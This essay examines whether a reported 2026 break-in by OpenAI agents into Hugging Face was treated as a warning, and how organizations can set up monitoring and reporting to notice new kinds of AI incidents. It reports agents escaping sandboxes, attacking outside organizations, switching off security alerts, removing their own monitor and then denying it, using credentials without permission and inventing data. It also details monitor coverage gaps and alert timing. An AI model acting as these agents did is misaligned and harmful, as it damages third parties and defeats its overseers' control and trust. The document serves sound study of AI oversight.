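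On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had ignored or missed signs before the attack. A spokesman replied by listing what the company had done since July. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that the list includes the published reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. The list as reported does not include an explanation of why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June.

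## Are AI warning events taken as warnings or explained away?

When OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, people outside the company had to decide what kind of event it was. Many called it a "warning shot" (here, a warning event), meaning an AI incident that does limited harm but is evidence of a larger danger. AI safety researchers had argued for years about whether such events would happen and whether anyone would learn from them.

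### What people expected before 2026

Optimists expected AI systems to fail in small ways before they failed in large ones. People cheat one another out of money long before any of them could seize a country, and many get caught. If AI abilities grow gradually, AI systems should also make clumsy attempts at fraud and deception first, and developers could learn from each one.

Others replied that gradual growth does not guarantee a visible failure. A ship's captain may get no warning of a mutiny, because sailors clever enough to plot will keep quiet until enough of them are ready. An AI system that aimed to seize control would need the power to do it, skill at deceiving people, and the judgment to know whether it would succeed. If the skill and judgment develop first, it will not try until it can win. Some optimists accepted this argument about attempts to take over the world, but still expected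 smaller deceptions, such as an AI system embezzling from the company it runs.

People might also see a failure and not take it seriously. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users, and many people found this funny. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation. Because nothing terrible has happened yet, people can disagree about whether a failure is a warning or an easily patched bug. Someone who promises to worry once there is a warning shot therefore hasn't committed to treating any particular event as one. Gwern compared Sydney's threats to those of a small child, which amuse adults because children are weak and nearly always grow up into decent people. Nobody has similar grounds for confidence about how AI systems will turn out.

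Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a related prediction in *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They pointed out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) does not destroy a tenth of the planet. They expected the first escapes to be rare and to happen in contrived tests, and thought the subject would no longer be news by the time AI systems made more competent attempts. If a weak system did cause a disaster, they thought people might conclude that smarter AI was needed to prevent the next one.

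Their main example was COVID-19, which made the whole world think about pandemics but did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses deadlier. They also described a drastic response. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. On this view, what follows a shock depends heavily on who has a plan ready.

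Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025) that an event serves as a warning only to people who already know what it would mean. She imagined an AI system killing several thousand patients in intensive care. In her scenario, one hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest.

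People who expect AI to be dangerous may recognize a real warning sooner, but they may also mistake an ordinary fault for one, which complicates Elmore's argument. She writes that when she first saw ChatGPT hold a conversation, she knew at once that AI more capable than people would arrive in her lifetime, and she left her field to campaign. Millions of others tried ChatGPT without drawing that conclusion. She reacted differently because of what she already believed, and that belief could be wrong.

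### How people read the July break-in

The July break-in was much easier to attribute than the hospital deaths Elmore discusses, because OpenAI identified its own agents as responsible five days after Hugging Face announced the attack. Hugging Face also already had a category for the attack. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Hugging Face said in its first announcement that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. This supports Elmore's point that people recognize what they have learned to expect.

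Even people close to OpenAI differed in how surprised they were. Toner (2026), a former member of the company's board, wrote that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and still did not know how to prevent one. Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a different reaction in November. A member of the security team had written to him that neither they nor anyone else in the world had seen anything like it. In Lanir's terms, the break-in was at most a situational surprise for Toner, but it may have been a fundamental one for the security team member.

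OpenAI also changed its account of the incident. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident "primarily as a security issue." It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. By 26 August, it was calling the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called it a wake-up call. According to the Indian Express, he reasoned that controlled tests had shown for months that agents would cheat and deceive to reach goals nobody intended, and now they had done so in the real world. This is a good argument because the tests came first, which makes it more convincing than an explanation devised afterward.

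Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, answered that calling an agent reckless is a category error. She argued that software has no purposes apart from what its developers specified, rewarded and tested, so when it deceives people, that is evidence about the developers' precautions. She thought the wording matters because people who blame the agent treat such incidents as an unavoidable part of building powerful AI and look to technical research for a solution, while those who blame the company ask for compulsory testing, incident reports and liability for foreseeable harm.

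Dignum is right about responsibility, but the agents' behavior can still be new and important. If a tiger escapes through a badly latched gate, the zoo is to blame, but the keepers also need to know that the tiger can work a latch. Dignum can accept this, because her objection is to technical solutions without enforcement. People can also reject the word "rogue" and still be alarmed. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus expected more incidents of this type, and in September he wrote that so-called rogue agents do what they are programmed to do.

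The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argued that the alarm itself was the problem, because commentators were repeating a story that suits AI companies by making their products sound immensely powerful. Some of the claims he cites are hard to defend, such as a blog post about agents founding "civilizations" and a congressman's claim that they had kamikaze members. His best point is that METR's investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether the agents were unusually capable or the safeguards unusually weak.

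Higgins goes too far when he denies that the agents were hacking and says they coordinated as instructed. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI found that they ran code on 41 of the machines that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). Even if Higgins distrusts OpenAI's figures, Hugging Face had its own evidence first and reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

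The break-in was also bad publicity for OpenAI. The Verge notes that it brought the company legal and regulatory trouble and helped a Chinese competitor, whose model Hugging Face used to contain the attack. Most of the experts The Verge interviewed cautioned against dismissing the incident as mere hype.

Two well-known skeptics, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have partly changed their minds. In 2025 they doubted that more capable models would necessarily escape human control, because much would depend on the organizations using them. The Indian Express reports that they now think companies have implemented basic controls less well than the two had expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. They still see no loss of control, since the agents were working on assigned tasks, people could intervene, and there is little evidence that agents have lasting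 goals of their own. Their revision is informative because they had published their expectations beforehand and could say which ones had failed.

### Was it only a misconfiguration?

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also attacked real organizations during security tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the models had breached three organizations, and that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems. According to Legal Reader's *OpenAI Reports New AI Safety Concerns*, Anthropic explained that the tests ran without normal cybersecurity protections, and that the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company.

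This account may well be true, but it is incomplete. Suppose testers tell a model that every computer it can reach is part of the exercise. If someone has left the internet connection open, the model may attack a real company while following its instructions, and the misconfiguration explains nearly everything. But if the model finds signs that its target is real and carries on, closing the connection would prevent the next intrusion without changing the model's behavior. To tell these cases apart, investigators need to know what the model had seen before it attacked. They can't learn that from the mix-up with the testing company. A developer that ends its investigation at the misconfiguration may stop too early, as the hospital did when it replaced its broken component.

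OpenAI's agents broke through barriers, whereas Anthropic's models had an open connection, so only OpenAI's case is evidence that agents can defeat containment. Both cases are evidence that models in a hacking test may attack organizations outside it.

### Recognizing a warning and acting on it

People can recognize a warning without acting on it, or act forcefully while denying that anything new has happened, as California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did. According to SDP Noticias' *California demanda a OpenAI por ciberataque de agentes de IA*, he dismissed science-fiction fantasies about uncontrollable AI and called the cyberattack by AI agents the foreseeable result of a company culture that put growth before safety. Yet his lawsuit seeks compensation and a court order against OpenAI's practices, which could restrict the company more than a statement about a new era would.

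A few days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX based on almost the opposite interpretation. They argued that the companies could not adequately control the systems they were creating, and asked for a halt to further development.

Others used the event to support what they already wanted. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for cyber defense (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). Many of them had just urged the government not to ban open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Safety advocates drew the opposite lesson. They thought open-weights models were only three to six months behind the ones that attacked Hugging Face, and users can sometimes remove the safeguards from open-weights models.

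Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) presented the hack mainly as a warning to people who defend computer systems. Altman was in Washington that week pressing for a fast rollout of OpenAI's latest model, which had taken part in the attack. In November he defended gradual release by arguing that some risks appear only when a system is used in the real world. That argument fits the July break-in poorly, because the agents were in an internal test that was supposed to have no outside contact.

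OpenAI did take some steps that slowed its own development. Infobae reports that the company moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause, which the Press Trust of India linked to an agent that had slipped past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. A pause gives rivals time to catch up, so it is better evidence that managers took the danger seriously than the phrase "warning shot" is. But OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume.

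Pressure also came from inside the industry. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* discusses a letter, apparently from employees of AI companies, and welcomes it for bringing the companies and supporters of a pause closer together. It also mentions a conspiracy theory that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind the letter. People who believe that AI companies profit from alarm can explain away even a call for restraint as marketing.

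Fortune (2026) reports that some AI security experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI," a reference to the 1979 American nuclear accident. The federal response was much weaker than that comparison suggests. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, but Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems.

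President Trump declined to slow AI development and, on the advice of executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, urged the industry to police itself, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). This decision alone does not show that he failed to recognize the warning, because he could have accepted that the agents had broken out and still thought that holding back American companies would be worse. Showing that he failed to recognize it would require evidence of what he thought had happened.

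Other governments wanted more information or more influence. Fifteen states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. 24 Chasa's *AI агенти на OpenAI укривали информация и отказвали да бъдат асистенти* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in September that Europe would shape global efforts to bring the most advanced AI under control. She planned to invite the heads of the leading AI companies to discuss it.

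Yudkowsky and Soares had described the world's reaction to earlier signs as a collective shrug. The reaction in 2026 was much stronger, so people who expected a visible failure to get attention were right. But skeptics correctly predicted that this attention would not produce agreement. Most people fitted the event to a policy they already favored. Narayanan and Kapoor stand out because they said what they had got wrong.

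### An ordinary failure or a new kind of event?

Longer Ramblings' *We have been warned* asks whether the July break-in happened because OpenAI was careless or because models this capable are fundamentally hard to contain. If OpenAI was careless, it could probably patch the problem for a while, and the warning would seem less important, but patches will keep failing if containment is fundamentally hard. Three kinds of evidence would help distinguish between these explanations.

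| Evidence | Expected from an ordinary containment failure | Expected from a new kind of event |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence after repair | The behavior stops causing harm once engineers close the gap | Agents find other ways out of a well-repaired system |
| Other developers | The problem follows one company's setup | It appears in companies with different setups |
| Growth with capability | Incidents depend mainly on the safeguards | More capable models cause more of them under the same safeguards |

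The failures have recurred. Agents regained internet access within two days of the July repair, and another agent got past a filter in September. But a careless company may also make careless repairs, so these failures would be stronger evidence if outside engineers had checked the repairs first.

Two incidents in October are harder to interpret. On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team. It may have applied the instruction too broadly. Three days later a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not. That could have been an attempt to avoid monitoring, or a copying error followed by a false report. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation." Neither agent escaped from a sandbox,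 so treating these incidents as a repeat of the July problem assumes they have the same cause.

Incidents at other developers count against Bonta's view that OpenAI's culture was to blame, at least as a complete explanation. Anthropic's models attacked outside organizations, and The Korea Times says other companies have since reported similar incidents. The cause could still be ordinary carelessness, because AI companies train and test their models in similar ways and may share the same bad habits.

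Whether incidents increase as models become more capable is the hardest thing to judge from public reports. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 17 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the first under a new reporting system. In one, a model answering a routine question about a California county found an exposed access key and used it without permission. In another, an agent secretly tried to reach a government database, then invented information to finish its task. Since any OpenAI employee can now report such behavior, the number of known incidents could rise even if the models did not change.

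Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests of an old model, reviews 200 of them and finds two incidents. It then runs 1,000 tests of a new model, reviews 600 and finds six. The number of incidents found has tripled, but the rate among reviewed tests is 1 percent both times. A fair comparison must also keep the tasks and safeguards the same, because an impossible task may lead agents to look for a way around it.

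Avcioglu reports that the research model mainly responsible for the July attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved only in parts of the incident. Scale alone therefore seems a poor explanation of their different roles, and differences in their training or assigned tasks may have mattered more.

This evidence would not settle the older worry that a system might hide its aims until it can achieve them. Known incidents come from agents that did not hide their behavior or hid it badly. A safe system and one that is hiding its aims could both behave well in every test, so the results would not distinguish them.

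Outsiders also have only part of the record. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. The more than 50 other incidents could change conclusions about recurrence and capability, depending on which models were involved and what OpenAI had already fixed.

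## What can be set up beforehand so that a new kind of event is noticed?

An organization can't write a procedure for an event nobody has imagined, but it can decide beforehand what staff will do with an observation that doesn't fit, including whom they tell and whether work stops in the meantime. OpenAI apparently had no such rule in May and June 2026, when its staff came across the agents' message board. The best-known advice on this comes from research on organizations that do dangerous work but seldom have accidents.

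### Organizations that seldom fail

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, and called them high-reliability organizations. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described five principles they thought such organizations shared.

| Principle | Meaning | A practice that applies it |
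|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small errors as possible signs of larger trouble | A sailor reports a lost tool, and flying stops until the crew finds it |
| Reluctance to simplify | Keep the details that a label would drop | Staff who compare an anomaly with an earlier one also list the differences |
| Sensitivity to operations | Know what is happening now, whatever the plan was | Nurses and doctors meet each shift to say what looks different |
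| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to recover from errors nobody prevented | Crews rehearse a failure without knowing what it will be |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank | The most junior sailor on deck can halt a launch |

A seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that his tool was missing. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so his superiors sent the planes in the air to bases on land while the crew searched the deck. The next day they commended him at a ceremony, which showed everyone else on board that they could admit a mistake.

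It is less clear that these habits cause reliability. The researchers chose organizations they thought had good records and looked for what those organizations had in common, but did not compare them with similar organizations that had bad records. A carrier also has a large budget and constant training, and in peacetime its commanders can usually stop flights. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins pointed out in 2007 that researchers had never settled how few accidents an organization must have to count as highly reliable.

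In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan warns that a perfect safety record can reflect luck rather than competence. No American nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident, but he found a long series of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, for example, a base in California launched an intercontinental missile on a scheduled test flight, apparently because nobody had thought to cancel it.

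Hospital wards allow a better comparison because there are many of them. Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed nurses in 125 hospital units about habits based on the five principles. Units with more of these habits reported fewer medication errors and patient falls over the next six months. This isn't proof, because well-staffed wards may have both better habits and fewer errors. But wards that take mistakes seriously should also report more of them, which would have hidden some of the benefit.

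Most of the principles are attitudes, and managers can easily believe they have an attitude they lack. It is easier to check whether people followed a rule.

### Writing down what should happen

Before a test or a flight, the people in charge can write down what they expect to observe and what they would find strange. Klein's fire commander at the plastics factory did this in his head when he expected the smoke to turn whitish within a minute. Writing expectations down matters more when days or weeks will pass before the outcome, because people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it.

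Some evidence from medicine suggests that this changes what people conclude. The health researchers Robert M. Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large American trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. After that, researchers had to register their main measure publicly before they began, and only 2 of the next 25 trials found a significant benefit on it. Other things changed too, but some of the earlier researchers seem to have chosen their main measure after seeing the results.

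Before a test like ExploitGym, someone could have predicted in writing that agents working on separate tasks would not message each other. The responders who found the message board would then have had a failed prediction to record, even if they thought the agents were only cheating.

People can't write down expectations about things they have never thought of. But the sentence about messages does not mention hacking or any other danger, so events its author never imagined could still contradict it. A list of things that should stay the same is probably more useful here than a list of threats.

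OpenAI's fixed tests resemble a list of known threats. According to *How we measure alignment*, the company often builds a test after identifying a failure, then tracks that failure in later models. To find other failures, it has AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones.

### Leaving the explanation blank

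Incident forms usually require a category, and busy people choose the closest one. An "unexplained" category lets them be accurate, but it helps only if the case stays open until somebody explains it. When an Apollo 13 oxygen tank would not drain, technicians boiled the oxygen out. That solved their immediate problem, but under this rule the case would have stayed open because they still didn't know why the tank would not drain.

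Doctors have used a category of this kind, fever of unknown origin, since 1961. The original definition required a temperature above 38.3 degrees Celsius on several occasions, an illness of more than three weeks, and no diagnosis after a week of study in hospital.

After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China created a reporting category for pneumonia of unknown cause to catch new diseases early. Such a category helps only if someone decides that a case belongs in it. Hospitals in Wuhan used it at the end of December 2019 to report the first recognized cases of COVID-19. By then some patients had been ill for weeks, and doctors in China had seldom used the category before.

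Open cases also pile up. If 20 anomalies a month stayed unexplained, staff would have 240 after a year. Each would need an owner and a review date. Someone would also have to compare them, because three unexplained events are more worrying if they resemble one another.

### Making those who want to continue prove their case

When people disagree about an unexplained event, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. At NASA, the engineers had to prove that Columbia was in danger. An organization can instead agree beforehand that whoever wants to continue must show that continuing is safe.

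The US Navy adopted such a rule after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. Its SUBSAFE program requires documentary evidence that the parts that keep water out of a submarine or help it recover from flooding are sound. If the record for a part is missing, inspectors can't assume that the part is good. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which the program had not certified. Better technology must explain some of this improvement, and flooding is not a new kind of danger. Still, the Navy has operated submarines under the rule for decades.

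A rule that stops work until someone proves it is safe must say what counts as proof, or nobody can meet it. People will also try to avoid triggering the rule. After STS-112, NASA's managers classified a foam loss as an "action" so that they didn't have to resolve it before the next launch. The rule also can't be applied to work that can't stop, as on Apollo 13.

OpenAI is working on an automatic version. According to the technology site Diario TI, it would pause an AI system's activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. If the person on call was asleep or unsure, the company would lose some computing time and the agents would not carry on unsupervised.

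### Looking where no alarm has sounded

An alarm detects the kinds of events its designers had in mind, or similar ones. Staff who investigate only alarms find out how many were false, but not how many events the alarms missed. They can estimate that number by also reviewing a random sample of cases that set off no alarm.

OpenAI included such a sample in the monitoring system it described in October, in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Inexpensive classifiers first screen the activity of OpenAI's models. The company is still evaluating whether they can detect unknown forms of misalignment, so it also sends a random 5 percent of the activity they did not flag to the next reviewer, which is another AI model rather than a person. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, activity from the most advanced training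 runs and from the company's own use of its coding tool, Codex, skips the classifiers and goes straight to that reviewer.

Random review is much better at finding events that recur than events that happen once. A 5 percent sample has only a 5 percent chance of including a single event. If the event happens *n* times, and the sample picks each occurrence independently, the chance of including at least one is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51 percent for 14 occurrences and 90 percent for 45. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the occurrences it sees, the chance of catching at least one of the 45 falls to 68 percent.

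OpenAI had reported a pattern of this sort in September. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes instructing itself to hide mistakes and invent missing data. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that about 2 percent of the model's internal summaries contained such notes. At that rate, someone who read 100 randomly chosen summaries would have had about an 87 percent chance of finding at least one that did.

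Sampling can't make up for activity that the monitors never receive. OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors on the cyber evaluations in which the July incident began. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the monitoring system for three weeks that summer. They found that about 10 percent of the Codex traffic it should have covered may have gone unreviewed between May and July. They did not assess OpenAI's later changes to the system, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from what they published.

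Another approach is to look for a sign that many different failures would produce. In January 2026 OpenAI described searching ChatGPT conversations for a decline in the user's mood, then using AI models to assess whether the chatbot had caused it. Conversations with such a decline were about twice as likely to contain a problem. This method can't be used when an agent works alone, as in a hacking test, because there is no user whose mood could decline.

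### Fifty-one alarms a month

Any of these devices will raise false alarms, which can far outnumber the correct ones. Suppose an organization logs 1,000 anomalies a month, one of which is of a new kind. If its reviewers recognize that one 90 percent of the time and wrongly flag 5 percent of the other 999, they will raise about 51 alarms a month on average (0.9 correct and 49.95 false), and fewer than 2 percent of them will be correct.

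It can still make sense to act on every alarm. Suppose a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and a missed event does 1,000, and let *p* be the chance that an alarm is right. Stopping is worthwhile when 1,000*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which happens when *p* exceeds about 0.1 percent. These alarms are right 1.8 percent of the time, far above that threshold. Stopping for all of them would cause about 50 units of harm a month and prevent 900 on average.

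However, the staff get about 55 false alarms for each true one. In a 1995 experiment, the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to an alarm roughly as often as it was right. Staff who did the same here would respond to only about one alarm in 56, and would probably miss the true one.

| Share of alarms staff act on | Chance of catching the event | Needless stops a month | Average monthly loss |
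|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 50 | 150 |
| Half | 45% | 25 | 575 |
| One in five | 18% | 10 | 830 |
| As many as are right (1.8%) | 1.6% | 1 | 985 |

Hospital staff get tired of alarms. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, cited estimates that 85 to 99 percent of alarms from medical devices needed no response. Staff sometimes turned the volume down or switched the alarms off. Over three and a half years, the commission had received reports of 80 deaths connected with alarms.

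A quick check before each stop can help. Suppose it costs 0.05, dismisses 80 percent of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5 percent of the true ones. Staff would then stop about 11 times a month and be right nearly 8 percent of the time. The average loss would rise slightly, from 150 to about 158, because the check would dismiss a few real events. But the check is worth having if staff would otherwise ignore even one alarm in 100, provided they act on every alarm it doesn't dismiss.

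OpenAI's monitoring works in stages for much the same reason, using more resources to investigate whatever still looks suspicious. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for customers, describes a flag as a sign that an agent's actions need review, not as proof that the agent disobeyed. This is sensible, since most flags are false alarms.

False alarms nevertheless limit when the system can alert people. Only alerts about the training of the most advanced models can wake someone at any hour. Alerts about other activity go out only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned them off for its internal use of Codex. The attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday, during an evaluation rather than a training run, so a similar alert today might wait until Monday. The planned automatic pause would matter most when an alert has to wait like this.

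### A place to report misalignment

On 16 September, OpenAI announced a procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* for cases that might not look like ordinary security incidents. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then assess what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They assign the case to one of three tracks, described in Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*.

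| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, and may involve outsiders | None |

Until then, by OpenAI's own admission, its disclosures had been "ad hoc," and it had often waited until it had several cases to report together (ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that one of the first six cases dated from October 2025, eleven months earlier.

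Under the framework, the team that saw the message board in May would have had somewhere to report it without having to decide whether it was a security breach. This may be the main way the framework helps people notice new events. Its deadlines are for publication and apply to cases OpenAI already more or less understands. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the company said the Hugging Face incident would have gone to the large investigation track, which has no deadline.

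Difficult investigations are worth leaving open because a deadline can push people into accepting the first plausible explanation. OpenAI says it may publish a preliminary notice before an investigation ends, though legal or security concerns could delay the details. It could set a deadline for that notice without rushing the explanation. Letting someone outside the company see the cases it decides not to publish would also help.

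The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, bases its reporting rules on the harm an incident causes. Developers have between two and fifteen days to make a first report to the authorities, depending on how serious the harm is. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident in which OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with posts does not fit neatly under either security breaches or serious harm. The message board in May would have been equally hard to classify, because it had not yet hurt anybody. OpenAI's framework covers such behavior but lets OpenAI decide what to publish. A rule with OpenAI's broad definition and the EU's fixed deadlines would be more likely to alert outsiders to a new kind of event before it did harm.

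### Testing an alarm on a known fire

When OpenAI replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in. But OpenAI ran this test itself, knowing what had happened, and nobody has published an independent validation.

Hindsight may also have shaped the monitors. In August, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had used "the hindsight of our investigation" to make its monitor better at finding the types of behavior in the incident. It is unclear whether the October replay used the same monitor, but anyone who worked on the system after July knew that agents might escape and leave one another messages.

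A real escape is better evidence. When an agent slipped past a network filter during training in September, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. That is a great improvement on May and June, but by September OpenAI's staff were watching for escapes to the internet, so the case doesn't show that they would notice a new kind of event.

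A harder test would use incidents that the people who build the monitors don't know about in advance. Outsiders could invent incidents of several unfamiliar kinds, hide them among ordinary activity and count how many were flagged to a person. OpenAI already uses simulated attacks and invented transcripts, but according to Diario TI, OpenAI has not published its detection rates. The test should also record what the person did next, because on 27 June the alarm worked but the run still continued.
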